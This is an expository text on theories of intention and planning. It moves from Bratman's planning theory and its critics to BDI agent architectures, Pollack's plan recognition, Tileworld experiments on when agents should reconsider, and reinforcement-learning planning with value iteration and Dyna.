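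The desire-belief model is harder to apply before anyone has acted. If Ana decides on Friday evening to buy the book on Saturday, there is no action yet for a desire and a belief to explain. Wanting to buy the book and expecting to buy it are not enough for her to intend to buy it, because the want and the expectation may have nothing to do with each other. In an example by Wayne Davis, someone pushes John out of a helicopter above a trout pond. John expects to scare the fish when he lands, and he wants to scare them because his arch-enemy is fishing there, but he doesn't intend to scare them.

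Davidson came to accept that people can intend something without having taken any step towards it. He then described an intention as an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable, and compared it to an interim report on what the agent currently thinks best. Bratman objected that people can decide between options when they know that neither is better. For example, Ana needs one copy of a book, and two bookshops are equally close and charge the same price. If intending to go to one means judging it better than the other, she can't intend to go to either. If it means judging it no worse, she intends to go to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) mentions a defence by Eugene Chislenko, who suggests that someone faced with such a choice can drift until one option stands out. But some options are too different to count as equal even though neither is better,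 and a small improvement in one doesn't make it better than the other.

Once Ana has picked a shop, she walks towards it, tells a friend to meet her there and stops thinking about the other one. Her opinion of the two shops hasn't changed, but she has settled where to go. Even a very strong desire can leave her undecided, since she may want the book more than she wants to stay at home and still be wondering whether to go.

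Desires also differ from intentions in that they can conflict without irrationality. Bratman could rationally want both to play basketball and to finish his paper today, knowing that he had time for only one, but it would be irrational for him to intend to do both. He acknowledged that this was only an indirect argument against the desire-belief model. His main strategy was to build a theory in which intentions are states distinct from desires and beliefs, and let readers judge whether it was plausible.

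### What an intention does

Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* appeared in 1987. In it he describes intentions by three things they do:

- They control conduct. When Saturday morning comes and Ana notices that it has, she will normally set out, whereas a desire only inclines her to.
- They resist reconsideration. She treats the question of whether to go as settled unless something reopens it.
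- They feed further reasoning. Because she is going, she has to think about how to pay.

An adopted plan is a structure of such intentions. Bratman notes that "plan" can mean either an abstract pattern of actions or the state of having a plan, and he uses it in the second sense. Adopted plans are usually hierarchical, with intentions about means nested inside intentions about ends. They are also usually partial. On Friday evening, Ana may have decided only to buy the book and come home, leaving the cash withdrawal and the route for the morning. A sequence without the withdrawal is invalid in the classical problem, but for Bratman such gaps are normal, and people fill them in as the time approaches.

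Bratman illustrates this with a flight to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. His intention to catch it raises the problem of how to get from his hotel to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he rules it out because he plans to meet an old friend then. That leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost. His earlier intentions thus determine which options are relevant and which are admissible, and he chooses among the admissible ones based on his ordinary desires and beliefs.

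Bratman denies that intending to fly is another reason to fly. If it were, people could create reasons for foolish acts merely by deciding on them. It would also be the wrong kind of pressure, because a reason can be outweighed, but someone who still intends to catch the flight can't let other considerations outweigh the need to reach the airport.

### Three norms, met and broken

The first norm is consistency. A person's intentions are weakly consistent if they could all fit into one internally consistent overall plan. Bratman requires strong consistency, which means that the overall plan must also be consistent with the person's beliefs, so that the person could do everything they intend if everything they believe is true.

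Suppose Ana intends to go to the shop at eleven and have lunch with her neighbour at one. If she believes she will be home by noon, she meets the norm. If she also intends to meet a friend at the station at eleven, and believes the station is twenty minutes from the shop, she breaks it.

The second norm is means-end coherence. In the form Bratman later adopted, it forbids a combination of three things:

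1. intending an end *E*
2. believing that *E* requires intending some means *M*
3. not intending *M*

At any given time, a plan needs only as much detail as the agent believes it needs by then. On Friday evening, Ana can put off deciding how to get cash. On Saturday, she is incoherent if she walks straight to the shop, still intending to buy the book and knowing that she has to get cash first, but does not intend to get any. She can fix this by deciding to go to the bank or by giving up the book. If she wrongly believes that the shop takes cards, she is coherent, although her plan will fail.

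The third norm is stability. Someone who has settled on doing something should normally not reconsider without a relevant change in what they believe or want, and should sometimes not reconsider even then. Ana meets this norm if she sees a little drizzle and keeps walking, but breaks it if she asks herself at every corner whether she really wants the book. If she learns that the shop has burned down, however, she can't rationally go on intending to buy the book there.

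Bratman tests the consistency norm with a pair of video games. A player tries to hit a target in each, one with each hand, knowing that the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both. Trying for both is sensible because it raises the chance of hitting one. If the player hits the first target through skill, the player seems to have hit it intentionally. But if that required intending to hit it, the player must have intended to hit the other one too, and the two intentions would be inconsistent with what the player knew. Bratman concludes that people can do something intentionally without intending to do it, and that the player intends only to try for each target. Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies states that resemble intentions, and that one could instead treat consistency as a norm that good reasons can override.

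### Why limited agents need plans

Deliberation takes time, so deciding on Friday means Ana doesn't have to deliberate when she may be hurried or distracted. It also lets her make other arrangements around her trip. Her neighbour can start cooking only if he can rely on her to be back for lunch.

These benefits would disappear if people reconsidered whenever they learned something new. Reconsidering costs effort, and it can unsettle other plans that depend on the first. Bratman therefore distinguishes cases by asking what would happen if the agent did stop to think again. Suppose Ana is on her way to the shop:

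| What she learns | What she would do after reconsidering | Is reconsidering worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| the book costs £1 more than she thought | still buy it there | no |
| a shop across town sells it for £1 less | switch | no, working out a new trip costs her more than £1 in trouble |
| a shop across town sells it for £15 less | switch | yes |

In the second case, her earlier intention makes it reasonable for her to carry on, even though she would have chosen the other shop if she had started from scratch.

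She can't consult such a table as she walks, since working out which row she is in would itself be a way of reconsidering. Bratman says that people rely instead on habits, which are reasonable if they serve the person's goals well enough over the long run. These habits also affect other people, since someone who rarely drops appointments is a better person to make plans with. Someone who knows that they finish what they start also has more reason to begin writing a book.

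This justification runs into a problem familiar from moral philosophy. A rule against breaking promises may have good effects overall, but J. J. C. Smart called it superstitious to obey the rule when breaking a promise would plainly be better. Similarly, the usefulness of a habit of not reconsidering doesn't seem to explain why Ana should follow it when she can see that reconsidering would be better. Bratman answers that she has to reconsider if it is obvious that she would do better to think again and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement.

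He thinks the designer of an artificial planner can build in whichever policy works best over the system's lifetime, even if that policy sometimes makes the system stick to a plan it would do better to drop. People have to be able to endorse their habits while acting on them, whereas the designer only needs an efficient system.

### Desires and beliefs again

Michael Ridge and Neil Sinhababu have both tried to revive the reduction of intention to desire and belief. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, gives conditions that he considers sufficient for an intention. Applied to Ana, they are:

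1. She desires to have the book.
2. She believes that Saturday morning will come, and that going to the shop then will make it more likely that she gets the book.
3. If she believed that Saturday morning had come, this desire and belief would motivate her strongly enough to set out, without further practical reasoning.

The strength of the motivation is the strength of the desire multiplied by how much the action would raise the chance of satisfying it. An intention is then a desire in the right position to make someone act. John in the helicopter has no intention because his desire would not make him do anything.

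Sinhababu argues that desires can produce the effects Bratman describes, and that these effects don't accompany every intention. For instance, desire directs attention, so it can prompt reasoning about means. People may know everything they need to find a way into their house without a key, but only work it out once they are locked out and want to get in.

The account explains ordinary cases simply. It has more trouble with the two equally good bookshops. Ana's desire for the book supports both trips equally, so something else has to explain why she would now set out for only one. The account also implies that the video-game player intends to hit both targets, so anyone who accepts it has to give up strong consistency as a strict requirement. Mintoff, in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, objects that reductive accounts conflict with long-standing views about how reconsideration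 depends on new information. Sinhababu limits his claim to human beings, however, and grants that one could build an artificial intelligence with intentions of Bratman's kind.

David Velleman reduced intention mainly to belief. On his early view, Ana's intention to go to the shop is an expectation that she will go. This expectation helps to make itself true because she wants to understand what she is doing. The norms on intention then look like ordinary requirements on belief. If Ana believes that she will buy the book and that she can't do so without getting cash, she ought to believe that she will get cash. Ratoff (2023), in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, also asks whether reasoning about what to do is a kind of reasoning about what is true.

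Bratman and others have made several objections:

- If people tend to make their expectations come true, someone who expects to trip over a step should be motivated to trip.
- A forgetful person may intend to post the bills on the way to work without believing that they will.
- People can be wrong about what they intend. Their beliefs may then be consistent while their intentions are incoherent, and we still count them as irrational.

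Defenders can reply to the second objection that an intention only raises a person's confidence that they will act. The third objection is more damaging because it involves a failure of planning with no corresponding failure of belief.

### Whether the norms are more than useful

Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny doubt that there are any norms requiring a person's intentions to fit together. Suppose Ana goes to buy a book and arrives at the shop without cash. She has wasted a walk and has no book, and both are good reasons for having gone to the bank first. According to Raz and Kolodny, the lack of fit between her intentions is not an additional fault. Kolodny compares the concern for coherence to a taste for "psychic tidiness".

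Bratman at first justified the norms by their usefulness. But a generally useful habit may not be useful on a particular occasion, so he looked for a reason that applies every time. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he argues that the norms track the conditions a planning agent must meet to govern itself. If Ana intends to be at both the shop and the station at eleven, it is unclear where she stands on what to do then, so it is hard to say that she is governing herself.

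Elijah Millgram doubts this argument in a review of Bratman's 2018 book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*. If self-governance is an end and coherent planning is a means to it, he argues, the argument assumes the link between ends and means that Raz and Kolodny question. He adds that people don't act as if they cared much about governing themselves, since they have children, take jobs with unpredictable employers and rearrange lunch by mobile phone at the last minute. He suggests that Bratman would do better to treat coherence as a precondition for there being any fact about what a planning agent has concluded.

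Another of Millgram's examples is harder to answer. A battalion commander who carries out other people's orders also has to plan coherently. A commander who fails to do so seems to make the same mistake as Ana, so self-governance is unlikely to explain what is wrong in both cases. Metapsychology's review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* expresses doubt that the practical benefits needed any supplement. Those benefits may be enough to explain why people plan, but they don't give Bratman the reason he wanted for each particular case.

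### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by ten tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you may change your mind once you have been paid.

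The money seems easy to get until you try to form the intention. By the afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking won't affect that, so you will have no reason to drink. You can foresee this at midnight, and if you already expect to change your mind, you don't intend to drink. The contract rules out tricks such as hypnosis or hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink.

Kavka concludes that people can't intend to do something just because having the intention would benefit them. Reasons for acting constrain intentions much as evidence constrains beliefs. Being settled on an action is therefore different from ordering oneself to do it, which anyone could do at will.

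Edward McClennen uses the puzzle to challenge Bratman. He argues that if the benefits of coordinating with one's future self justify stable plans, a policy of sticking to them should cover this case too, because a person who reliably followed it could form the intention, collect the million and then drink. Bratman replies that by the afternoon drinking would obviously be silly, and that his defence of stability doesn't extend to obvious cases. This reply is consistent with the rest of his theory, but it means that his rational agent doesn't get the money. Bratman allows that McClennen's policy might be the right one to build into a machine.

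### Plans in an unstable world

Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, thinks that Bratman gives too much weight to keeping to existing intentions. In his 1987 book, Bratman set aside cases in which people drop an intention without reconsidering it, as someone might drop a plan to play bridge during an earthquake. Makowski argues that smaller upheavals are common in travel, business and politics. He proposes a further norm, plasticity, a readiness to modify a plan as circumstances change. A plastic planner deliberately leaves some means undecided and keeps alternatives in mind.

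In one of his examples, a traveller plans to visit Japan as part of a larger plan to see Asia. When a tsunami floods the area, the traveller starts planning a visit to Singapore instead. In another, a businessman prepares only for a merger, spends heavily on it and loses a great deal when the other company withdraws.

Bratman can accommodate much of this. He notes in his 2017 paper that when someone sensibly revises a lower-level plan, the higher-level plan can still connect what they do over time. The traveller gives up on Japan but still plans to visit Asia. Similarly, if Ana's usual shop is shut, she can go to another one without giving up her plan to get the book. Makowski's traveller also seems to reconsider in the ordinary way, so the example doesn't clearly show an intention dropped without reconsideration. But the businessman made his mistake before anything had changed, when he failed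 to prepare an alternative, and none of the three norms forbids that failure.

### Whether one state does all this

Bratman describes intentions by their roles and leaves open what in the brain fills those roles. Burnston, in *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action*, argues that no single state fills them all. He opposes the view that a reasoning system produces an intention and the motor system carries it out. An intention to grasp an ice cream fits many hand movements, so its content doesn't determine which one the motor system should make.

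In the models Burnston favours, possible actions compete in the systems for perception and movement until one crosses a threshold. When people have to start reaching before they know which of several targets is correct, their hands first move towards the average position of the targets, which suggests that they prepare several movements at once. Verbal thoughts such as "get the ice cream" can bias the competition without determining its result. Burnston finds a counterpart to Bratman's commitment in these models, because people become less sensitive to new information after a choice crosses the threshold. He concludes that "intention" covers several kinds of state with different roles.

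Most of this evidence concerns choices made within seconds. Burnston suggests that mental images and learned sequences could extend the account to longer plans, such as making porridge, but Ana's decision has to last from Friday evening until Saturday morning and organise other decisions in between. Even if he is right, her intentions about the day can still be consistent or inconsistent. He instead casts doubt on the idea that one inner state explains why she sets out, refuses to reconsider and thinks about cash.

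### Commitment and search compared

A classical planner can return valid plans for two errands that Ana could not both run on the same morning, but a planner of Bratman's kind could not adopt both plans. Unlike the search definition, Bratman's account requires a planner to keep track of what it has already decided, rule out new options that conflict with those decisions, return to unfinished plans in time and act when the time comes.

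In another respect, Bratman's norms require less than validity does in classical AI. The norms concern how Ana's intentions fit with one another and with her beliefs, while validity depends on the start state and actions in the problem. If Ana wrongly believes that the shop takes cards, her plan can meet all three norms and still fail when she tries to pay.

The theory also does not specify how an agent finds the means to its ends. Ana might search forwards from home, work backwards from the book, remember last Saturday's trip or ask someone. Bratman explains which options she should consider, but not how they occur to her. The filter also needs a way to check whether she can carry out all her intentions together. If her beliefs take the form of a classical planning problem, this means deciding whether a valid plan exists, which Bylander proved to be PSPACE-complete. An agent with limited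 time will often have to settle for a rough check, and the computer architecture that Bratman designed with Israel and Pollack needed a filter that took little computation. There is a separate dispute about whether an agent trained by reinforcement learning could do the same work without any intentions.

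## Knowing a recipe and having a plan

A security guard may know exactly how to rob the bank where she works without planning to rob it. She has a recipe, a known way of bringing something about. To have an adopted plan, she would also have to intend to use it. The word "plan" can mean either, and AI researchers long used it for both. In 1990 Martha Pollack, one of Bratman's co-authors at SRI, proposed distinguishing the two. *Generating, Recognizing and Communicating Intentions in Human-Computer Collaboration* (Rich and Sidner, 2007) follows her terminology, using "recipe" for knowledge of how to achieve a goal and "plan" for a structure of intentions.

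Collagen is a toolkit for building software assistants that work alongside a user. Its recipes and plans can look identical, since both are trees with a task at the top and smaller tasks below it. If a recipe for getting cash is only in the library, the assistant knows that one can go to the bank and withdraw money. When Collagen applies that recipe to a task in the assistant's plan, it copies the two steps into the plan tree, and the assistant then intends them.

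### Four conditions for having a plan

Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, summarise Pollack's analysis. An agent has a plan to do α by doing the acts β₁, …, βₙ if four things are true:

1. The agent believes that doing β₁, …, βₙ would amount to doing α.
2. The agent believes that they can do each of these acts.
3. The agent intends to do each of them.
4. The agent intends to do α by doing them.

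For Ana, α is getting the book home and the acts are the five steps of the errand. Removing one condition at a time shows what each contributes.

Suppose she intends to buy the copy the bookseller has put aside for her, but doubts that it is the right title. The first condition fails because she doesn't believe that the trip would get her the book she wants. She has a plan to make the trip, but only hopes that it will get her that book.

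If she has lost her bank card and doesn't think she can withdraw money, the second condition fails. She still knows the recipe and could explain it to someone with a card.

The third condition fails if she knows the steps and believes she could take them, but hasn't decided to go. The security guard is in this position, and so is Ana when she works out the trip for her neighbour. The fourth condition fails here too, since nobody can intend to get a book by taking steps they don't intend to take.

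However, the fourth condition can fail on its own. Suppose the shop has one copy left and Ana's neighbour wants it. Ana knows that her five steps will leave the neighbour without a copy, believes she can take them and intends to take each one. She meets the first three conditions for a plan to deprive her neighbour of the book, but she has no such plan because she doesn't intend to take the steps as a way of depriving anyone.

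In *Knowledge About Planning*, Horton and Hirst (1993) describe a plan in Pollack's sense as a set of mental attitudes towards a structured object. A classical planner returns only the object. Pollack's four conditions, like Bratman's norms, don't require the plan to be valid, so Ana can meet them all even if she wrongly expects to pay by card.

Grosz and Kraus also found the conditions too strict because the agent must know a complete recipe. In one of their examples, Kate buys a bicycle that comes in pieces with instructions. She plans to build it, but so far she knows only where to find out how. Her plan for maintaining her car might include paying someone else to change the oil, so the oil change would not be her own act. Grosz and Kraus therefore extended Pollack's definition to cover partial knowledge of a recipe and work that the agent contracts out. The first extension covers Ana's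 plan on Friday evening, when she has decided to get the book but hasn't decided how to pay for it.

### Understanding someone whose plan rests on a mistake

Pollack developed her analysis to help programs answer questions. A helpful answer often depends on what the person asking is trying to do, so researchers in the 1980s wrote programs that inferred the user's plan. In *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers*, Pollack (1986) objected that these programs assumed that the user had the same beliefs about actions as the program did. James Allen's influential system, for example, used a single set of action descriptions for both the system's beliefs and the user's. Such a program can't easily infer a plan that would not work, because by its own beliefs the steps don't lead to the goal.

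In Pollack's main example, a user wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to set the file's permissions so that only faculty members can read it. The best answer depends on what is wrong with the plan:

| What the answerer believes | Fault in the plan | Helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| the system has no such setting | the user can't carry out the step | suggest a password-protected directory instead |
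| the setting exists, but Tom is the system manager and can read everything | the step won't achieve the goal | give the command and warn that it won't keep Tom out |
| the user knows that Tom is a faculty member | the answerer can't see why the user expects it to work | ask what the user means |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart because in both, the user says how one act is supposed to lead to another, and the answerer thinks it won't. Pollack distinguishes them by looking for a further belief that would explain the user's expectation. In the second row, the user may think that restricting a file to a group keeps out everyone else, because they don't know that managers are exempt. Or the user may know about the exemption but not that Tom is the manager. Each explanation calls for a different correction. In the third row, the answerer can find no explanation, just as nobody could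 explain why someone who wanted to talk to Kathy would ask how to stand on their head.

Pollack built these ideas into SPIRIT, a program that answered questions about computer mail. It handled only a few key examples, so it shows that the method can work but not how widely it applies. Its formal rules covered only "simple plans", in which doing one act amounts to doing the next. For example, typing a command amounts to deleting a message. Ana's errand is not a simple plan, because withdrawing cash makes it possible to buy a book but doesn't amount to buying one.

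### An architecture with both recipes and plans

The computer architecture that Bratman and colleagues proposed in 1988 keeps recipes in a plan library, as part of what the agent believes. It stores adopted plans separately, as structured intentions. Four processes work on them:

- The means-end reasoner looks at plans that still have gaps and proposes ways to fill them.
- The opportunity analyser proposes options in response to changes in the environment, whether or not they serve an existing plan.
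- The filtering process has two parts. A compatibility filter checks each option against the adopted plans, and a filter override looks for options important enough to consider even if they conflict with those plans.
- Deliberation weighs the options that get through, using beliefs and desires, and turns the winner into an intention.

Suppose Ana has just set out for the bank when a friend pulls up and offers to drive her straight to the bookshop. The opportunity analyser proposes accepting the ride. She can't ride to the shop and walk to the bank at the same time, so the option fails the compatibility filter. Meanwhile, the override checks the option against its own conditions. Suppose one of these is that the option saves her at least 15 minutes.

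If the lift would save five minutes, the override isn't triggered, and Ana thanks her friend and walks on without weighing the offer. If it would save 20 minutes, the override reopens the question of going to the bank. Ana deliberates between the two options, taking into account that with the lift she would arrive at the shop without cash. If her friend has none to lend, she keeps to her plan. If her friend can lend her some, she may accept the lift and drop the visit to the bank. She would then still intend to buy the book but have no way to pay for it, so the means-end reasoner would propose borrowing the money.

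The same offer could have passed the filter on Friday evening, when her plan didn't yet include the bank. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan to buy the book that leaves the means of payment open. A partial plan therefore rules out fewer options than a more detailed one and leaves more to deliberate about later.

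The filter saves effort only if running it takes much less effort than deliberating. One proposal is to check only whether two actions overlap in time and place, which a computer can do in polynomial time for an important class of cases. A quick filter may be "leaky" and admit options that conflict with the plan, or "clogged" and block options that don't. Ana's filter would be clogged if it rejected the lift even though her friend was happy to stop at the bank.

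Architectures of this kind became known as belief-desire-intention (BDI) systems. *Planning Agents* identifies the Procedural Reasoning System, which Georgeff and Lansky described in 1987, as the first to be implemented. Cariani points out in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that even if intentions are really combinations of desires and beliefs, a designer has reason to represent them separately as long as they have a different function from desires.

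### When thinking again pays

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders its plan because of a conflicting option, and bold when it ignores such an option. They illustrate both with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty screen and brings a new picture tube because it expects the old one to be burnt out.

| What Rosie finds | Reconsiders? | Result | Did this pay? |
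|---|---|---|---|
| the contrast is turned off | yes | turns it up, which is far cheaper | yes |
| the old tube is repairable | yes | repairs it, a slight gain that cost too much time to work out | no |
| the old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | yes | replaces it as planned | no |
| an inferior spare tube is lying there | no | fits the one she brought | yes |
| a slightly better spare is lying there, and comparing them would be easy | no | fits the one she brought | no |
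| a slightly better spare is lying there, but comparing them would delay important work | no | fits the one she brought | yes |

In the last case Rosie is right to use the worse tube, just as Ana was right not to cross town to save £1.

No override could avoid all the bad cases. It would have to trigger exactly when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, and the agent could then adopt every option that triggered it without deliberating. A designer therefore has to choose which mistakes to risk. For example, Rosie should usually reconsider replacing a picture tube if tubes are expensive, but she should usually ignore a different spare if the tubes are all much alike.

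The 1988 paper does not specify the conditions for the override. Researchers tried to make the agent's commitment more precise, some with logic and others with simulations.

### Intention as a persistent goal

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque took the first approach. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, define commitment by the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. An agent *x* has a persistent goal that φ be true if:

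1. *x* believes that φ is not true yet.
2. *x* has the goal that φ become true later.
3. *x* will not drop that goal before coming to believe either that φ is true or that it never will be.

In symbols, with □ for "always from now on",

P-GOAL(*x*, φ) = BEL(*x*, ¬φ) ∧ GOAL(*x*, LATER φ) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(*x*, φ) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬φ), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER φ)).

BEFORE(*p*, *q*) means that if *q* ever becomes true, *p* becomes true first. To intend an action is to have a persistent goal of having done it, with the requirement that the agent believes, just before acting, that they are about to do it. This requirement excludes doing it by accident.

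The definition separates what Ana intends from what she merely expects. She expects the walk to wear down her shoes, but if she came home with the book and found the soles unworn, she wouldn't go out again to wear them down.

The third condition is too strong for ordinary intentions. If Ana loses interest in the author on the way to the bank, she cannot drop the goal under this condition, because she neither has the book nor thinks it impossible to get. The condition also concerns what she will actually do, so if she gets bored and goes home halfway, she never had a persistent goal of getting the book. Yet the natural description is that she intended to get it and gave up too easily, which is the kind of failure Bratman's norm of stability is meant to criticise.

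Cohen and Levesque also define a weaker persistent goal, which the agent may drop when it no longer believes that some further condition holds, for instance that the author is worth reading. This lets Ana change her mind for a reason. But the logic does not determine which reasons should count, so a designer still faces the problem of the filter override.

### Experiments in Tileworld

In 1990 Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld, a simulated environment for testing how firmly an agent should stick to its plans. As Cariani describes it, an agent moves around a square grid with obstacles, one square at a time and never diagonally. It earns points by pushing tiles into holes, which differ in value and appear at unpredictable times. The task is an abstract version of a robot delivering messages around an office.

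The agent had the 1988 architecture. One version of its deliberation simply chose the hole with the highest score. Another estimated how good a hole was for the walking involved:

likely value = score ÷ (distance from agent to hole + 2 × the sum of the distances from the hole to the tiles it needs).

Suppose one hole is worth 6 points, is four steps away and needs one tile, which lies one step from the hole. Its likely value is 6 ÷ (4 + 2) = 1. Another hole is worth 10 points, is six steps away and needs two tiles, which lie three and four steps from it. Its likely value is 10 ÷ (6 + 6 + 8) = 0.5. The first version would choose the 10-point hole, and the second would choose the 6-point hole.

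The filter override compared only the holes' scores. It reopened deliberation when a new hole was worth over *v* points more than the current one, with *v* a threshold the experimenters could vary. With *v* = 3, an agent heading for the 6-point hole would ignore a new one worth 8 but stop to consider one worth 10. It might then keep to its plan, since the likely value of the 10-point hole could still be lower. When *v* was minus infinity, the agent deliberated about every option, which made it as cautious as possible.

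The calculation above takes a computer almost no time, which limits what Tileworld can show about filtering. Pollack and Ringuette noted that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is so simple. The architecture is meant for agents whose deliberation takes substantial time or computation.

In a later variant of Tileworld, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a timer instead of a filter. Their bold agent reconsidered only after finishing what it was doing, their cautious agent reconsidered at every tick of the clock, and a third kind did so after a fixed number of ticks. The bold agent performed better when the world changed slowly, because it wasted no time deliberating, while the cautious agent performed best when the world changed very fast.

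Which agent does better can depend on how long a hole stays open. Suppose thinking and taking a step each take one tick, and a hole is ten steps away. The bold agent thinks once and arrives after 11 ticks. The cautious agent thinks before every step and arrives after 20. If the hole stays open for 15 ticks, only the bold agent fills it. If the hole closes after four ticks, the bold agent has taken three steps and wastes the other seven, while the cautious agent can turn to another hole the next time it thinks.

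These results support Bratman's claim that stable plans are useful to agents with limited time, and they also show that how stable a plan should be depends on how fast the world changes. They don't show that agents should use a timer to decide when to reconsider. As Cariani objects, a good reason to reconsider comes from a change in the world or in the agent, and the mere passage of time is a poor substitute. Ana, for example, should be able to consider a lift before her next scheduled rethink.

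### Cariani's proposal

Cariani wants a rule that takes little effort to apply and is not tied to one task. Comparing scores is easy, but it works only where there are scores. Comparing how desirable the new option and the current plan are overall would be a natural generalisation, but it would require most of the work of deliberation, so the filter would save very little effort.

Martijn Schut and colleagues instead treated whether to deliberate as a decision in itself. In one of their Tileworld models, the agent compares its distance from the hole it is aiming for with an estimate of the value of deliberating. This estimate is the average distance to a location on the grid divided by the number of new holes since the agent last deliberated. If the target is six steps away and the average distance is ten, the agent carries on after one new hole, because 10 ÷ 1 = 10 is more than six, but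 reconsiders after two, because 10 ÷ 2 = 5 is less. Cariani sees no reason to favour these two quantities over others, such as the value of the new holes, and doubts that describing such a simple check as reasoning about reasoning explains anything.

His own proposal uses whichever factors affect how desirable an option is and are known to the agent at almost no cost. He calls them known determinants of desirability. The agent should reconsider if, for at least one such factor *dᵢ*,

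*dᵢ*(new option) − *dᵢ*(current intention) > τᵢ,

where τᵢ is a threshold for that factor. In Tileworld the factors might be a hole's value and its nearness. Pollack and Ringuette's override is the special case in which only value counts.

For Ana, the factors might include time and money, with thresholds of 15 minutes and £5. A lift that saves 20 minutes passes the time threshold, so she stops to think about it without yet working out how she would pay for the book. A shop that sells the book for £1 less passes neither threshold. The rule compares an option only with what she has already decided about the same question, in this case where to go next. If her friend also mentions a film that evening and she has decided nothing about the evening, the override does not prompt her to consider it. In Cariani's account, ordinary deliberation takes up new questions when they become relevant.

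The rule will sometimes give the wrong result. An offer that saves ten minutes and £4 passes neither threshold, although Ana might have accepted it if she had considered both savings together. Cariani accepts that a test that takes little effort must be an imperfect guide to what an agent would decide after deliberating. But the rule's usefulness depends on choosing the right factors and thresholds for each agent, and he has not yet tested in simulation whether it does better than its rivals.

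## Reinforcement learning: planning with a world model, and agents trained without one

Tileworld's agents earned points for filling holes, and the experimenters gave them a method for estimating which hole was worth travelling to. In reinforcement learning, an agent also earns points, called rewards, but it has to work out how much reward each situation is likely to lead to. Planning with a world model is one way to do this, and it doesn't require the agent to commit to a course of action.

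### Reward, value and one update

The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on if it acts as well as possible. The Bellman equation relates the value of each state to the values of the states that could come next:

*V*(*s*) = maxₐ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) [*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′)].

*P* is the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′, and *R* is the reward for that step. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best next action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, averaged over the possible outcomes.

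Suppose each action in Ana's errand has a reward of −1, getting home with the book adds 10, and the worn card reader rejects her card with probability 0.2. When she is at home, she can also drop the errand for a reward of 0. Later rewards count in full, so γ = 1. A computer can find the values by value iteration, which starts with every value at 0 and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation to every state, using the values from the previous round. Each round is called a sweep.

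| State | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 | Sweep 4 | Sweep 5 | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the shop with the book | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| at the shop with cash | −1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| at the bank with cash | −1 | −1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| at the bank without cash | −1 | −1 | −1 | 4.4 | 5.48 | 5.75 |
| at home (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 | 4.75 |

In the fourth sweep, the update for the bank without cash is

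−1 + 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (−1) = 4.4.

The first −1 is the penalty for trying the machine, and 7 is the value of being at the bank with cash. The last term covers the case where the machine rejects her card, which leaves her in the same state. Until this sweep, walking home and giving up seemed the best choice at the bank. With each sweep, the reward for the book affects the values of states further from the goal, and it reaches the start in the fifth.

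The errand takes 5.25 actions on average, so its value at the start is 10 − 5.25 = 4.75. If the book were worth only 5 to Ana, the errand would be worth −0.25 and she would do better to stay at home. A classical planner can't make this comparison. Someone still has to decide what the book is worth, but the calculation then shows whether the errand is worth doing.

### Planning in the background and at the moment of choice

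In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto define planning as any computation that uses a world model to produce or improve a policy. In the errand, the world model consists of the probabilities and rewards in the Bellman equation. Value iteration therefore counts as planning, although it produces values rather than a sequence of actions. The policy is to choose whichever action has the highest expected reward plus value. If the card reader works the first time, Ana takes the same five steps following this policy as in the classical plan.

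The definition also covers searching for a path through states and searching through unfinished plans. Sutton and Barto set the second method aside because it is difficult to apply efficiently when actions have random outcomes.

They regard planning and learning as nearly the same process. In one common method, the agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward will follow if it takes action *a* in state *s*, and after each step it makes the update

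*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ maxₐ′ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)],

where *r* is the reward it received and α sets how far the estimate moves. If the step really happened, the update is learning. If the world model supplied the step, the same update is planning.

Sutton's Dyna learns from both real actions and a world model. After each real action, a Dyna agent updates its estimate of that action's value and records the result in its world model. It then picks some actions it remembers, looks up what the model predicts for each, and updates those estimates too. Suppose Ana gets the book home for the first time after much wandering. If she learned only from real steps, the trip would teach her the value of only the last one, walking home from the shop with the book, and she would need more trips to learn the value of each earlier step. If she goes over the remembered steps that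 evening, she can learn the value of all of them, back to the first, without another trip.

In a simulated maze with 47 squares, an agent that learned only from real steps needed about 25 trips to find a nearly optimal route. With five simulated steps for each real one, it needed about five trips, and with 50 it needed about three. But planning depends on the world model being right. In another maze, the experimenters opened a shortcut after the agent had learned a longer route. The Dyna agent never found the shortcut because its world model did not include it, and more planning only made the agent less likely to explore. A modified version found it by adding a bonus, during simulation, to actions it had not tried for a long time.

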